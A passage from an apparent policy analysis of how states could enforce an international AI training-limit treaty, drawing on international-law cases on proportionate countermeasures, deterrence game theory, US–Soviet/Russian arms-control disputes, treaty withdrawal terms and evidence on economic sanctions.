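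The clearest example of excess followed the Naulilaa affair of 1914, in which Portuguese soldiers in Angola shot three Germans. The Germans had come to ask permission to import food. The three Swiss arbitrators, de Meuron, Guex and Fazy (1929), in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne*, blamed a series of misunderstandings on an interpreter who barely knew Portuguese. When the Germans' leader tried to ride away from the fort, a Portuguese lieutenant seized his bridle, thought the German was aiming his rifle, and ordered the soldiers to fire. German forces responded by attacking six Portuguese forts and posts in the seven weeks from 31 October. The arbitrators did not decide whether a reprisal had to be even roughly proportionate to the offence, but they held that one out of all proportion to it was unlawful. They added that Germany owed some restraint, because in August a German detachment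 had attacked a Portuguese post in Mozambique, wrongly believing that the two countries were at war. State A's own past mistakes could count against it in the same way.

In a closer case, in 1978, Pan American planned six flights a week from the American West Coast to Paris, with a change to a smaller plane in London. France said that a 1946 agreement did not allow the change. On 3 May French police surrounded a Pan American plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with its passengers still on board. The United States then prepared to ban Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris until Pan American could resume its flights. The two governments agreed on arbitration the day before the ban was due to start, so it never took effect.

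The tribunal still gave a non-binding opinion on the ban in *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (United Nations, 1978). It considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. On that basis, it thought the ban was not "clearly disproportionate", although the ban would have hurt the French airlines rather more than France had hurt Pan American. The tribunal admitted that its judgment was very approximate, and one of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about it.

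A countermeasure can be disproportionate because of the kind of right it takes away, even if the injured state's own losses are huge. When Hungary abandoned its joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube in 1989, Czechoslovakia had almost finished the works at Gabčíkovo and faced heavy losses if they stood idle. In October 1992 it dammed the river at a place where it held both banks and sent 80 to 90% of the water down a canal to its own power plant. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997) acknowledges how serious Czechoslovakia's problems were, but holds that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that belonged to both countries.

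The International Court of Justice also found that Czechoslovakia was entitled to begin preparing the diversion in 1991 but not to put it into operation, according to the court's press release on the judgment, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). By the same reasoning, A could probably develop a way to lock B's chips before it knew whether using it would be proportionate, as long as developing it broke none of A's own promises. B might take the preparation as a warning.

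The arbitrators in 1928 and 1978 asked whether a response was plainly excessive. The commission chose the stricter word "commensurate" because it feared that a looser test would invite abuse. According to its commentary, a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one, as the American flight ban did. Withholding chips is therefore easier to justify as a response to a hidden chip cluster than closing a port to B's fishing boats. A should also choose a target that limits harm to others. In 2007, arbitrators ruled against Mexico's soft-drink tax partly because Mexico could have put pressure on the United States without harming investors protected by the treaty.

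### Measuring an injury that is only a risk

Pan American lost passengers and Hungary lost water, but if B trains a forbidden model and nothing goes wrong, A may have lost only some of its safety. One way to estimate that loss is to multiply what a catastrophe would cost A, say $20 trillion, by the amount that B's run raised the probability of one.

| Added chance of a catastrophe | Expected loss to A |
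|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $20 million |

Permanently disabling 10,000 of B's chips would cost B about $310 million. That is a small fraction of A's expected loss in the first two rows but more than 15 times its expected loss in the third. Nobody can say which row is right, so A could justify almost any response by choosing the estimate that suits it, and a tribunal would have good reason to distrust the method.

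A would do better to rely on facts it can prove. Under the commentary, a state may count the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects and the seriousness of the breach, as well as any measurable loss. A can show that B hid 625 times the permitted number of chips, and perhaps how far the run went. It can add that the ceiling is useless to every party if states may hide clusters, an argument from principle like the one the United States made in 1978.

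B is also unlikely to be the only source of the risk. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, ruling on American limits on cotton yarn from Pakistan, held that a state could not blame one exporter for all the damage that several had caused, and cited Article 51 in support. If A's own companies have been training large models, A should not attribute the whole danger from AI to B.

The simplest proportionate response is about the same size and kind as the breach. B has hidden 10,000 chips from monitoring, so A might deprive B of the use of about 10,000 chips until inspectors can see the hidden ones.

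### The deterrence floor

Game theorists study deterrence with a repeated game, in which two players face the same choice again and again. Suppose A and B each get 3 points a month if both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 that month. Once the other side starts punishing, the cheater gets 1 a month.

B also cares less about next month than about this one. Let w be the weight it puts on a point next month compared with a point now, so that a point in two months is worth w × w, and so on. The weight is lower if B's leaders are impatient or expect the agreement to collapse soon. If B complies for ever, its total is

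3 + 3w + 3w^2 + … = 3 / (1 − w).

If B cheats and A punishes it from the next month onwards, its total is

5 + w + w^2 + … = 5 + w / (1 − w).

Complying is at least as good as breaching when 3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5.

In practice, punishments start late. If B cheats for k months before A responds, it earns 5 points a month until then and 1 point a month afterwards, for a weighted total of (5 − 4w^k) / (1 − w). Complying is at least as good only if w^k ≥ 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, w^6 is 0.53 and w^7 is 0.48, so A must respond within six months.

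Punishment also has to last long enough. The last column of the next table gives the shortest punishment that would deter B if both sides went back to complying afterwards. The table uses a weight of 0.9, which gives B a total of 30 points if it always complies.

| Months of cheating before A responds | B's total if the punishment never ends | Shortest punishment that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 2 months |
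| 2 | 17.6 | 3 months |
| 3 | 20.8 | 5 months |
| 4 | 23.8 | 8 months |
| 5 | 26.4 | 12 months |
| 6 | 28.7 | 21 months |
| 7 | 30.9 | None |

The count begins when B starts cheating, which may be long before A notices. If A takes four months to find the site and then gives the Vienna Convention's three months' notice before suspending the treaty, it responds after seven months, and no length of punishment at this level would have deterred B. The long punishments in the lower rows also conflict with the law, because A must lift a countermeasure once B has stopped the breach and repaired the harm, even if B gained more than it lost.

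### Whether there is room between them

To compare the floor with the ceiling, suppose B's secret cluster is worth $20 million a month more to it than complying would be. Each point in the game is then worth $10 million. A response that starts after k months and never ends deters B only if it costs B at least $20 million × (1 − w^k) / w^k a month.

| A responds after | Monthly cost that the response must impose on B |
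|---|---|
| 1 month | $2.2 million |
| 3 months | $7.4 million |
| 5 months | $13.9 million |
| 6 months | $17.6 million |
| 12 months | $50.8 million |

At the rental prices used earlier, holding back the 2,000 promised chips costs B about $2.9 million a month, which is enough to deter B if A acts within a month. Locking 10,000 of B's declared chips costs it about $14.4 million a month, which is enough if A acts within five months. The lock is close to an equal response, since the hidden cluster also has 10,000 chips. So there is room between the floor and the ceiling for about five months, after which an equal response no longer deters.

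A late responder could argue that the principle at stake justifies more than an equal response, as the United States did in 1978. Adding retorsion would be safer, and retorsion need not end when B complies. A could, for instance, refuse B new chip licences for several years, but this works only if A still sells B something that B wants. If B valued the secret model at $1 billion a month, none of these measures would cost B nearly that much.

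### Gains that later punishment cannot undo

The repeated game is a misleading model if one successful breach could end the game. Suppose that after six months B's project gives it such a large advantage that it collects 10 points a month from then on, whatever A does. A finds the project after one month and punishes B at once, but doesn't stop the project. B still gets 62 points in total, about twice the 30 it would get by complying. If the project might fail, B's expected total is about 14 points plus 48 times its chance of success, so B does better by cheating if it thinks that chance is more than about one in three.

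In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by *punishment*, which threatens B with harm that outweighs its gain, from deterrence by *denial*, which convinces B that it will not get the gain at all. Only denial works against a decisive advantage, so A has to stop the project before it succeeds, for example by putting inspectors in the building or making the chips useless. The proposal known as MAIM relies on denial, with states threatening to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished.

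Denial leaves A less time to check its evidence than deterrence does. A can spend four months confirming an ordinary breach and still deter the next one, but it might not have four months if the project could be decisive. The shorter time doesn't raise the legal limit on A's response, and the ban on force still applies.

### Mistaken accusations

So far we have assumed that A punishes only real breaches. But at the odds calculated earlier, most first alarms would be false, and strict retaliation works badly when there are false alarms.

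In *tit for tat*, each side complies if it believes that the other complied last month and retaliates if it believes that the other cheated. The rule won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which players always knew what the others had done. Suppose instead that A mistakes a warehouse for a data centre. A retaliates in March by setting aside its own duties, B retaliates in April, A retaliates again in May, and so on. Each month the side that retaliates gets 5 points and the side that complies gets 0, so each averages 2.5, less than the 3 it got when both complied. One more mistake leaves both sides retaliating every month for 1 point each. If each has a 5% chance every month of wrongly accusing the other when it has complied, they reach that state after about 30 months on average, and the rule never returns them to compliance.

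If each side overlooks a third of the breaches it sees, at random, both average about 2.9 points a month with the same 5% rate of false accusations. A state that always cheated against this policy would average about 2.3, so it would still do better to comply. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that, for these payoffs, such a rule can safely overlook at most about a third of breaches. If A overlooked half of all breaches, a constant cheater would average 3 and lose nothing in the long run.

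A government could let small or doubtful breaches pass, such as a chip register that is 20 chips short, rather than choose at random which ones to overlook. It could still always respond when the owner of a large cluster refuses an inspection. Forgiveness is too dangerous if a single overlooked breach could be decisive.

The 1978 air dispute shows how escalation can start even when both sides know the facts. Pan American landed despite the French refusal, the police turned its plane back, and the American authorities prepared their ban. The tribunal could not tell whether the United States wanted to restore equality between the two sides, speed up a settlement or make an example of France for other countries, and it thought France might have misread the measure too. It advised states to treat a countermeasure as a bet on their opponent's wisdom, not its weakness. A can reduce the danger of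 escalation by telling B exactly what the response is for and what would end it.

### Whether to punish or to help

The discussion so far assumes that B breaks the agreement deliberately, after weighing the gains against the risks. *On Compliance* (1993), by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that most breaches have other causes. The treaty may be ambiguous, or the government may lack the means to carry it out or need more time to adjust. In the paper's view, governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and sanctions are too costly and too rare to explain why they keep them. It favours managing compliance through openness, procedures for settling disputed readings, practical help, and repeated demands that a government justify itself to the other parties.

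The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because governments mostly sign treaties that require little change from what they would have done anyway. A *deep* agreement, which requires a large change, gives its parties more to gain by cheating and so needs stronger enforcement. In the repeated game, if cheating yields 9 points instead of 5, w^k must be at least 0.75, and at a weight of 0.9 A has two months to respond instead of six.

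Neither side can easily prove its case from the record, because governments tend to avoid demanding agreements that they cannot enforce. Parties have also combined the two approaches. In 1995 Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, that it could not stop producing the chemicals on time. The other members supported international funding for the changeover but expected Russia to report its data and restrict its exports. Donors later paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000.

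The MIRI draft would be a very deep agreement, since it forbids training runs that companies already carry out, so Downs and his colleagues seem closer to the truth about a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. But many breaches would look more like Russia's. A poor country might not have enough inspectors to find smuggled chips, and a laboratory might honestly miscount the FLOP in a series of small runs. If A punished those breaches as harshly as a secret project, governments would stop reporting them. A reasonable policy would be to help governments that report their own breaches and punish only breaches that were concealed.

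### What happens after detection

A threat of punishment deters B only if B expects A to carry it out. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later directed the US arms control agency, made this point in *After Detection—What?* (1961), when negotiators were working on ways to detect secret nuclear tests. He argued that detection would not deter a violator that expected to gain more from the violation than it would lose from the response. He also warned that the injured government would find it politically difficult to respond, since it would have to persuade its public to accept new burdens and risks while the violator disputed the evidence.

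Germany's rearmament shows that the response to a breach can be weak even when nobody disputes the facts. In March 1935 Germany announced conscription, in open breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Britain, France and Italy protested in April, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% of the size of Britain's, far more than Versailles allowed.

In the repeated game, A deters B only if the chance that A detects the breach, times the chance that A then responds, times w^k, is at least 0.5. Suppose B thinks that A has an 80% chance of finding the cluster and a 60% chance of responding if it does. The product is 48%, so B would gain by cheating however quickly A acted. Even if better satellites made detection certain, a 60% chance of a response would deter B only if A acted within the first month. B would also know that A's chip companies would lose sales if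 A responded and might lobby against it.

### Whether fear of a race is enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a treaty against building superintelligence might need hardly any enforcement, because a race to build it would endanger even the winner. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, rivals may attack the project before it is finished. A system that gained such an advantage would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to learn to control it. Even a controlled system could let the few people who ran it overpower their own government.

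They therefore model the choice as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. The table gives one state's payoffs in their example.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, and that once leaders understood the danger, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

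The conclusion depends heavily on the 2 assigned to racing against a rival who holds back. If a government put this value at 9, it would need to be at least 50% sure of its rival's restraint. If it chose a value above 10, no amount of trust would be enough. Some American officials seem to value winning highly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails. An autocrat might also welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman consider a danger.

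Leaders who fear superintelligence may still build it if they distrust each other. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. To change that decision, verification would have to bring the 20% below 10%.

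Their argument also covers only superintelligence. They expect attempts to control AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A state could break the MIRI draft's low ceiling for ordinary commercial gain without much fear of starting a war. The 3, 5 and 1 payoffs fit that kind of cheating better than the trust dilemma does.

Fear of conflict helps enforce an agreement only if rivals can find a prohibited project and disrupt it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that a standoff based on threats of sabotage would stay stable without both abilities. They think rivals can probably see and disrupt each other's projects at present, because advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. If B could train a dangerous model at a few small sites, it would be less deterred, and A would have more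 to fear and might attack on weaker evidence.

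## Suspending or leaving the agreement

State A can stop keeping some of its promises to State B long before it considers sabotage. This is the mildest response that breaks a treaty promise, and A can do it alone.

A can stop performing a single duty as a countermeasure, which leaves the treaty in force. For instance, it can refuse to send B its half-yearly list of chips until B admits inspectors. If B's breach is material, A can also suspend part or all of the treaty, but this releases both sides from the suspended part. If A suspends the ceiling on training between the two of them, B's next run above 10^24 FLOP no longer breaks it.

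Withdrawal ends the treaty for the state that leaves and, if there are only two parties, for both. It doesn't require a breach. Arms-control treaties usually let a party leave after a notice period if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. To come back, the state would need a new agreement, and in the United States a new treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The United States has tried different versions of these responses in three disputes with Moscow.

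### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither superpower could attack and expect to block the retaliation. Large radars take longer to build than any other part of a national missile defence, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edges, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar deep inside Siberia that faced across Soviet territory.

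The White House published its accusations in January 1984. Kaplan (1985), in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, called the radar the most critical of them. Soviet officials continued to say that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but some of them knew this was untrue. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Communist Party official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna pointed in a direction the treaty did not allow.

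The United States responded to the radar by refusing to conclude START, the treaty it was negotiating with the Soviet Union to cut both countries' strategic nuclear weapons, rather than by suspending the ABM Treaty. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that no such agreement was possible until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, and that halting construction would not be enough. It also reserved the right to declare a material breach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, President Reagan's advisers had already recommended declaring one, which would have let the United States end the ABM Treaty or commit a similar violation. Reagan did not do so.

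Soviet offers improved as the pressure continued. Moscow stopped construction in October 1987 and in July 1988 offered to dismantle the radar, on conditions that Washington rejected. It then suggested running the radar jointly, and later turning it into an international space centre. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised President Bush to take it down unconditionally, and the public admission followed in October. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first signs of demolition in May 1990. Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991.

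The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States left after six months' notice because it wanted defences against missiles from smaller states.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001.

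In 2008 Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States raised it privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, but did not give the missile's Russian name until late 2017. Until then, Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant.

The Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, explained the evidence in November 2018. The treaty let a country test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia had fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a banned missile. Russia replied that the missile's range was 480 kilometres and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, saying that American missile-defence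 launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed a 9M729 near Moscow, but the Americans did not attend, and the foreign officers who did could not tell from the display how far the missile flew.

The American response built up slowly. Diplomats met several times, including in the treaty's commission. In December 2017 the United States restricted trade with two Russian companies and began researching a missile of its own, and the treaty allowed such research. By then Russia had deployed the 9M729. On 4 December 2018 the United States declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended the treaty too. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty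 would have banned.

Russia kept its 9M729 missile. It promised for a while not to deploy such weapons unless the United States did, though the United States said Russia already had. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025. That October, Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, in one case from more than 1,200 kilometres away.

### New START

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, told each other when missiles moved and inspected each other's bases. They paused inspections during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He blamed Western support for Ukraine but promised to keep to the treaty's limits on weapons.

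The United States considered the suspension invalid, so it held that Russia was still bound and in breach. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes its response, which was largely in kind. In March the United States withheld its half-yearly data, though in May it published its total numbers of warheads and launchers, a small part of that data. From 1 June it stopped reporting the movements of its missiles, cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors and withheld flight data from missile tests. It notified Russia beforehand and offered to reverse the measures if Russia complied. It also kept to the limits on weapons and, under older agreements, kept warning Russia of missile launches and major exercises.

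The steps fit the conditions for countermeasures well, but they did not bring Russia back into compliance. A State Department official said in June that Moscow had refused to change course, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Both governments still said they were keeping to the limits, but without inspections neither could properly count the warheads on the other's missiles.

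In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a better one. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

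### Why the radar came down and the missile stayed

The Soviet Union wanted to keep the ABM Treaty because it restrained the missile defences that Reagan hoped to build in space. It also wanted START, so the United States could put pressure on Moscow by threatening the ABM Treaty and withholding START. Russia was much less attached to the INF Treaty. Its officials had complained for years that it bound Russia but not China or other neighbours. Trump gave China's missiles as one of his reasons for leaving, so Russia also had reason to doubt that destroying the 9M729 would save the treaty.

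Timing also mattered, because the United States could wait six years over an unfinished radar, but Russia had already deployed missiles by the time the United States threatened to leave the INF Treaty. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States had almost nothing to suspend except the ban itself. Under New START, by contrast, it could withhold data and visas while still observing the limits.

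The Soviet Union may have backed down as much because of a change of leader as because of American pressure. Arms Control Wonk (2019) connects the two, since Gorbachev wanted and needed a treaty on strategic forces, and the radar stood in its way. With New START, the American measures could not address Russia's actual grievance, which was the arming of Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that American and Russian officials had settled earlier disputes under the first START treaty through diplomacy and the treaty's joint commission.

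Before State A suspends any part of the agreement, it should work out whether State B still wants the agreement. If B does, even a small suspension may worry it, but if B would be glad to see the agreement end, suspending all of it gives B what it wants.

### Answering a forbidden run with another

Suppose A responds to B's hidden training run by training its own model above the ceiling. If the danger is that somebody loses control of a model, A's run only adds to it. Responding in kind makes more sense in a missile dispute, because one side's missiles can deter the other from firing. Say each run above the ceiling has an independent 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. A's response then raises the total risk from 1% to about 2%. If A and B keep answering each other until each has done five runs, the risk is close to 10%.

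A also can't return to its earlier position by deleting its new model, because its engineers would still know which methods had worked and would take that knowledge to their next jobs. As the methods spread, the existing ceiling would protect everyone less. By contrast, if the United States had loaded extra warheads onto its missiles in 2023, it could have taken them off again.

The measures Washington took in 2023 are a better model, but withholding information would be riskier under an AI agreement. When the United States and Russia stopped exchanging data, each could still count the other's missile silos from space, whereas satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. If A shuts out B's inspectors, B may conclude that A is racing too. A should therefore start by withholding the agreement's other benefits.

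| What A owes under the treaty | Should A withhold it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Promised chips and computing time | Yes, first | B loses something it wants, and A can deliver it later |
| Detailed data on A's own data centres | Yes, in part | A can hand it over later, and can publish totals in the meantime |
| Routine visits by B's own inspectors | Only if other measures fail | A should keep cameras running and save the recordings for B |
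| Challenge inspections | No | They are part of settling the dispute, and A needs the same right in B |
| Warnings of accidents and of planned training runs | No | A late warning is useless |
| Non-interference with satellites | No | A relies on its own satellites to watch B |
| The training ceiling, research limits and the limit on unmonitored chips | No | Breaking them creates the danger that the treaty exists to prevent |

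The MIRI draft would limit how much information A could withhold. The United States and China would each place auditors in the other's high-risk organisations, and A might send B's auditors home. But the agreement's technical body would have to pass everything it collects to both governments unfiltered, so B would still receive the international inspectors' reports on A. This would weaken A's leverage but also make B less likely to panic.

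### Staying bound while a rival races ahead

Many governments would reject the advice to keep the ceiling. A may have accepted the ceiling only because B did, and the law on material breach takes account of that. A state that keeps its promise may fall behind permanently. If A promised never to train above the ceiling, whatever B did, B would also have less reason to fear being caught.

The strength of this argument depends on what A fears. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B's project will let B dominate A, and that a matching project would cut this to 2%. If domination and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, matching B makes sense only if A's own runs add less than 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. That limit would be lower if B responded by speeding up.

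A can often wait before suspending the ceiling, though, because its declared chips would let it catch up quickly. Suppose A has 100,000 H100-equivalents in monitored data centres, running existing models as the draft permits. B trains in secret on 10,000 chips for 90 days and reaches about 39 times the ceiling. If A then switched all its chips to training, it would pass B's total in 10 days, even if B never stopped. A could privately give B a date on which it will suspend the ceiling if the site is still closed to inspectors, and try other measures in the meantime.

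A reserve of chips is less useful if B has found better methods, or if B's model can do AI research and so improve its successors. In that case B's lead might grow faster than A's extra chips could close it. But a matching run that starts weeks behind would not protect A much either, and A would do better to stop B's project than to copy it.

Preparing to race can also go wrong. The United States began its missile research in 2017 partly to push Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty. The research was lawful and quickly produced a missile, but Russia did not change course. If A drew up plans for a large training run and hired people to carry them out, B might take this as proof that A had always meant to leave.

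### Leaving under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has no end date. A party may withdraw on the usual ground that its supreme interests are at risk, but must give 12 months' notice. New START required three months' notice, and the ABM and INF treaties six.

During those 12 months the departing state must make itself unable to build dangerous AI. It must either move its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster large enough to need monitoring out of its territory, into the control of someone the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find. They want such strict terms because one departure could start a race, and because a state that has verifiably given up its chips gives the others less reason to attack it.

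If A left and gave up the 100,000 chips in its data centres, it would lose about $3.1 billion in hardware, along with the hospital and company services that run on it. That should discourage a state from leaving on a whim, but it might also discourage states from joining.

The terms work badly when A wants to leave because B has cheated. A would have to give up its declared chips while B kept its hidden ones, and during the notice year B's 10,000 chips could do about 160 times the forbidden amount of training. So A would instead suspend the treaty for material breach, unless the parties had excluded that right. But if suspension lets a state keep its chips and stop the monitoring, a state that wants to race could invent a breach to avoid the exit terms. The parties could prevent this by agreeing that inspectors will keep monitoring the chips during any suspension.

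A state that has decided to race may simply refuse to hand over its hardware. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite the penalties. Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side shut them down permanently, build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, or put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Any of these would expose a compliant party to a mistaken or malicious shutdown. The parties would also have to accept them at the start, because a government already planning to leave would have no reason to do so.

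## Economic sanctions

State A can also put pressure on State B through trade and finance while the treaty stays in force. About 600 sanctions programmes were running worldwide in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier, according to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*. In most years the United States accounts for almost half of them.

### How sanctions put pressure on a government

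Sanctions may persuade a government that its policy costs more than it is worth, or hurt companies and voters, who then press the government to change course. How quickly sanctions work depends on the measure.

| Measure | What it does | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | Taxes the target's goods, so its exporters lose sales | Months, because importers have stocks and signed contracts |
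| Import ban | Ends those sales and cuts the foreign currency the target earns | Weeks to months, and less if other countries buy the goods |
| Export ban | Deprives the target of goods it needs | When its stocks run out |
| Asset freeze | Locks up the target's money and property abroad | Hours |
| Exclusion from payments | Stops the target's banks from moving money across borders | Days |
| Travel ban | Keeps out officials, business leaders or researchers | At once, though the cost is mostly personal |
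| Listing | Forbids a country's citizens and companies to deal with a named firm or person | Days to weeks, as banks and suppliers drop the name |

An American sanctions listing reaches further than most, because banks everywhere need dollars and would rather lose one customer than their access to American banks. The United States can add *secondary sanctions*, which penalise foreign companies that keep dealing with the target.

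Sanctions usually damage an economy well before they produce any political result. *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (2022) cites a 2021 estimate by Gutmann and colleagues that sanctions reduce a country's growth by 2.2 percentage points in the first year and 1.8 in the second. Sanctioned countries also find other customers. China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and about 75% in early 2023, after European buyers left.

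### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and splits some of them by target, goal or phase to give 204 observations. It scores each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government achieved its aim, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. The two scores are multiplied, and a result of 9 or more is a success, so a partly achieved aim with a modest contribution from sanctions counts.

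By that standard, 34% of the observations were successes. The rate was 51% for modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, but only about 30% for weakening a rival's military or forcing another major change of policy. Sanctions against friendly countries succeeded 46% of the time and those against adversaries 19%. Seven of the nine successes against adversaries also involved military force or the threat of it. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average. If A wants B to give up a secret project that B values highly, the lower rates are the relevant ones.

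*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examines an earlier edition of the same data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape rejected 18 because force had settled them, eight because there was no evidence that the target had made the concession, six because they were not economic sanctions, and three because the outcome was unclear. That left five successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

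Much of the gap arises because Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they worked without force. Pape's question is closer to A's situation, since A may not lawfully use force to punish a breach, but his stricter count omits the ways sanctions can make other kinds of pressure more effective.

Neither count includes many threats that worked. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found only five cases in Hufbauer's earlier data that ended before anyone imposed sanctions, and four were complete successes. Drezner then examined American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where threats are easier to observe because governments make them openly. Threats that the United States never had to carry out won larger concessions than the sanctions it imposed. This is less clear for security disputes, where a government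 risks more by backing down.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, built a dataset of 1,412 cases that includes threats. Their success rate doubles depending on what counts:

| Definition of success | All cases | Cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave way, fully or partly | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave way or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% | 56% |

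On the broader definition, 45% of successes came at the threat stage. But nearly half of all cases were trade disputes, which usually have lower stakes than a secret weapons or AI project.

The most comprehensive recent data, used by Felbermayr and colleagues, cover 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. Of the 455 that cited human rights as an aim, about 40% ended in full or partial success, 15% failed, and about 40% are still in force. These outcomes are based on public statements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, which have a reason to describe a retreat as a success.

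It is also hard to say what makes sanctions succeed. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 possible factors in every combination. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution reliably predicted success for both threatened and imposed sanctions. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) found that almost four decades of research had produced no consensus on the main factors.

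### Why these figures are hard to read

Suppose a state threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Forty give in at once to avoid them. The state drops its threat against 20 others and imposes sanctions on the remaining 40, of which eight give in. The imposed sanctions worked 20% of the time, but threats and sanctions together worked 48% of the time. Counting only imposed sanctions understates how well sanctions work, because the governments most afraid of them had already given in.

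Other selection effects bias the measured success rate in both directions. No dataset records the cases where a government obeyed a rule because it feared sanctions. Governments may threaten sanctions mainly when they expect to win, which raises the rate, or impose sanctions they expect to fail because voters want action, which lowers it.

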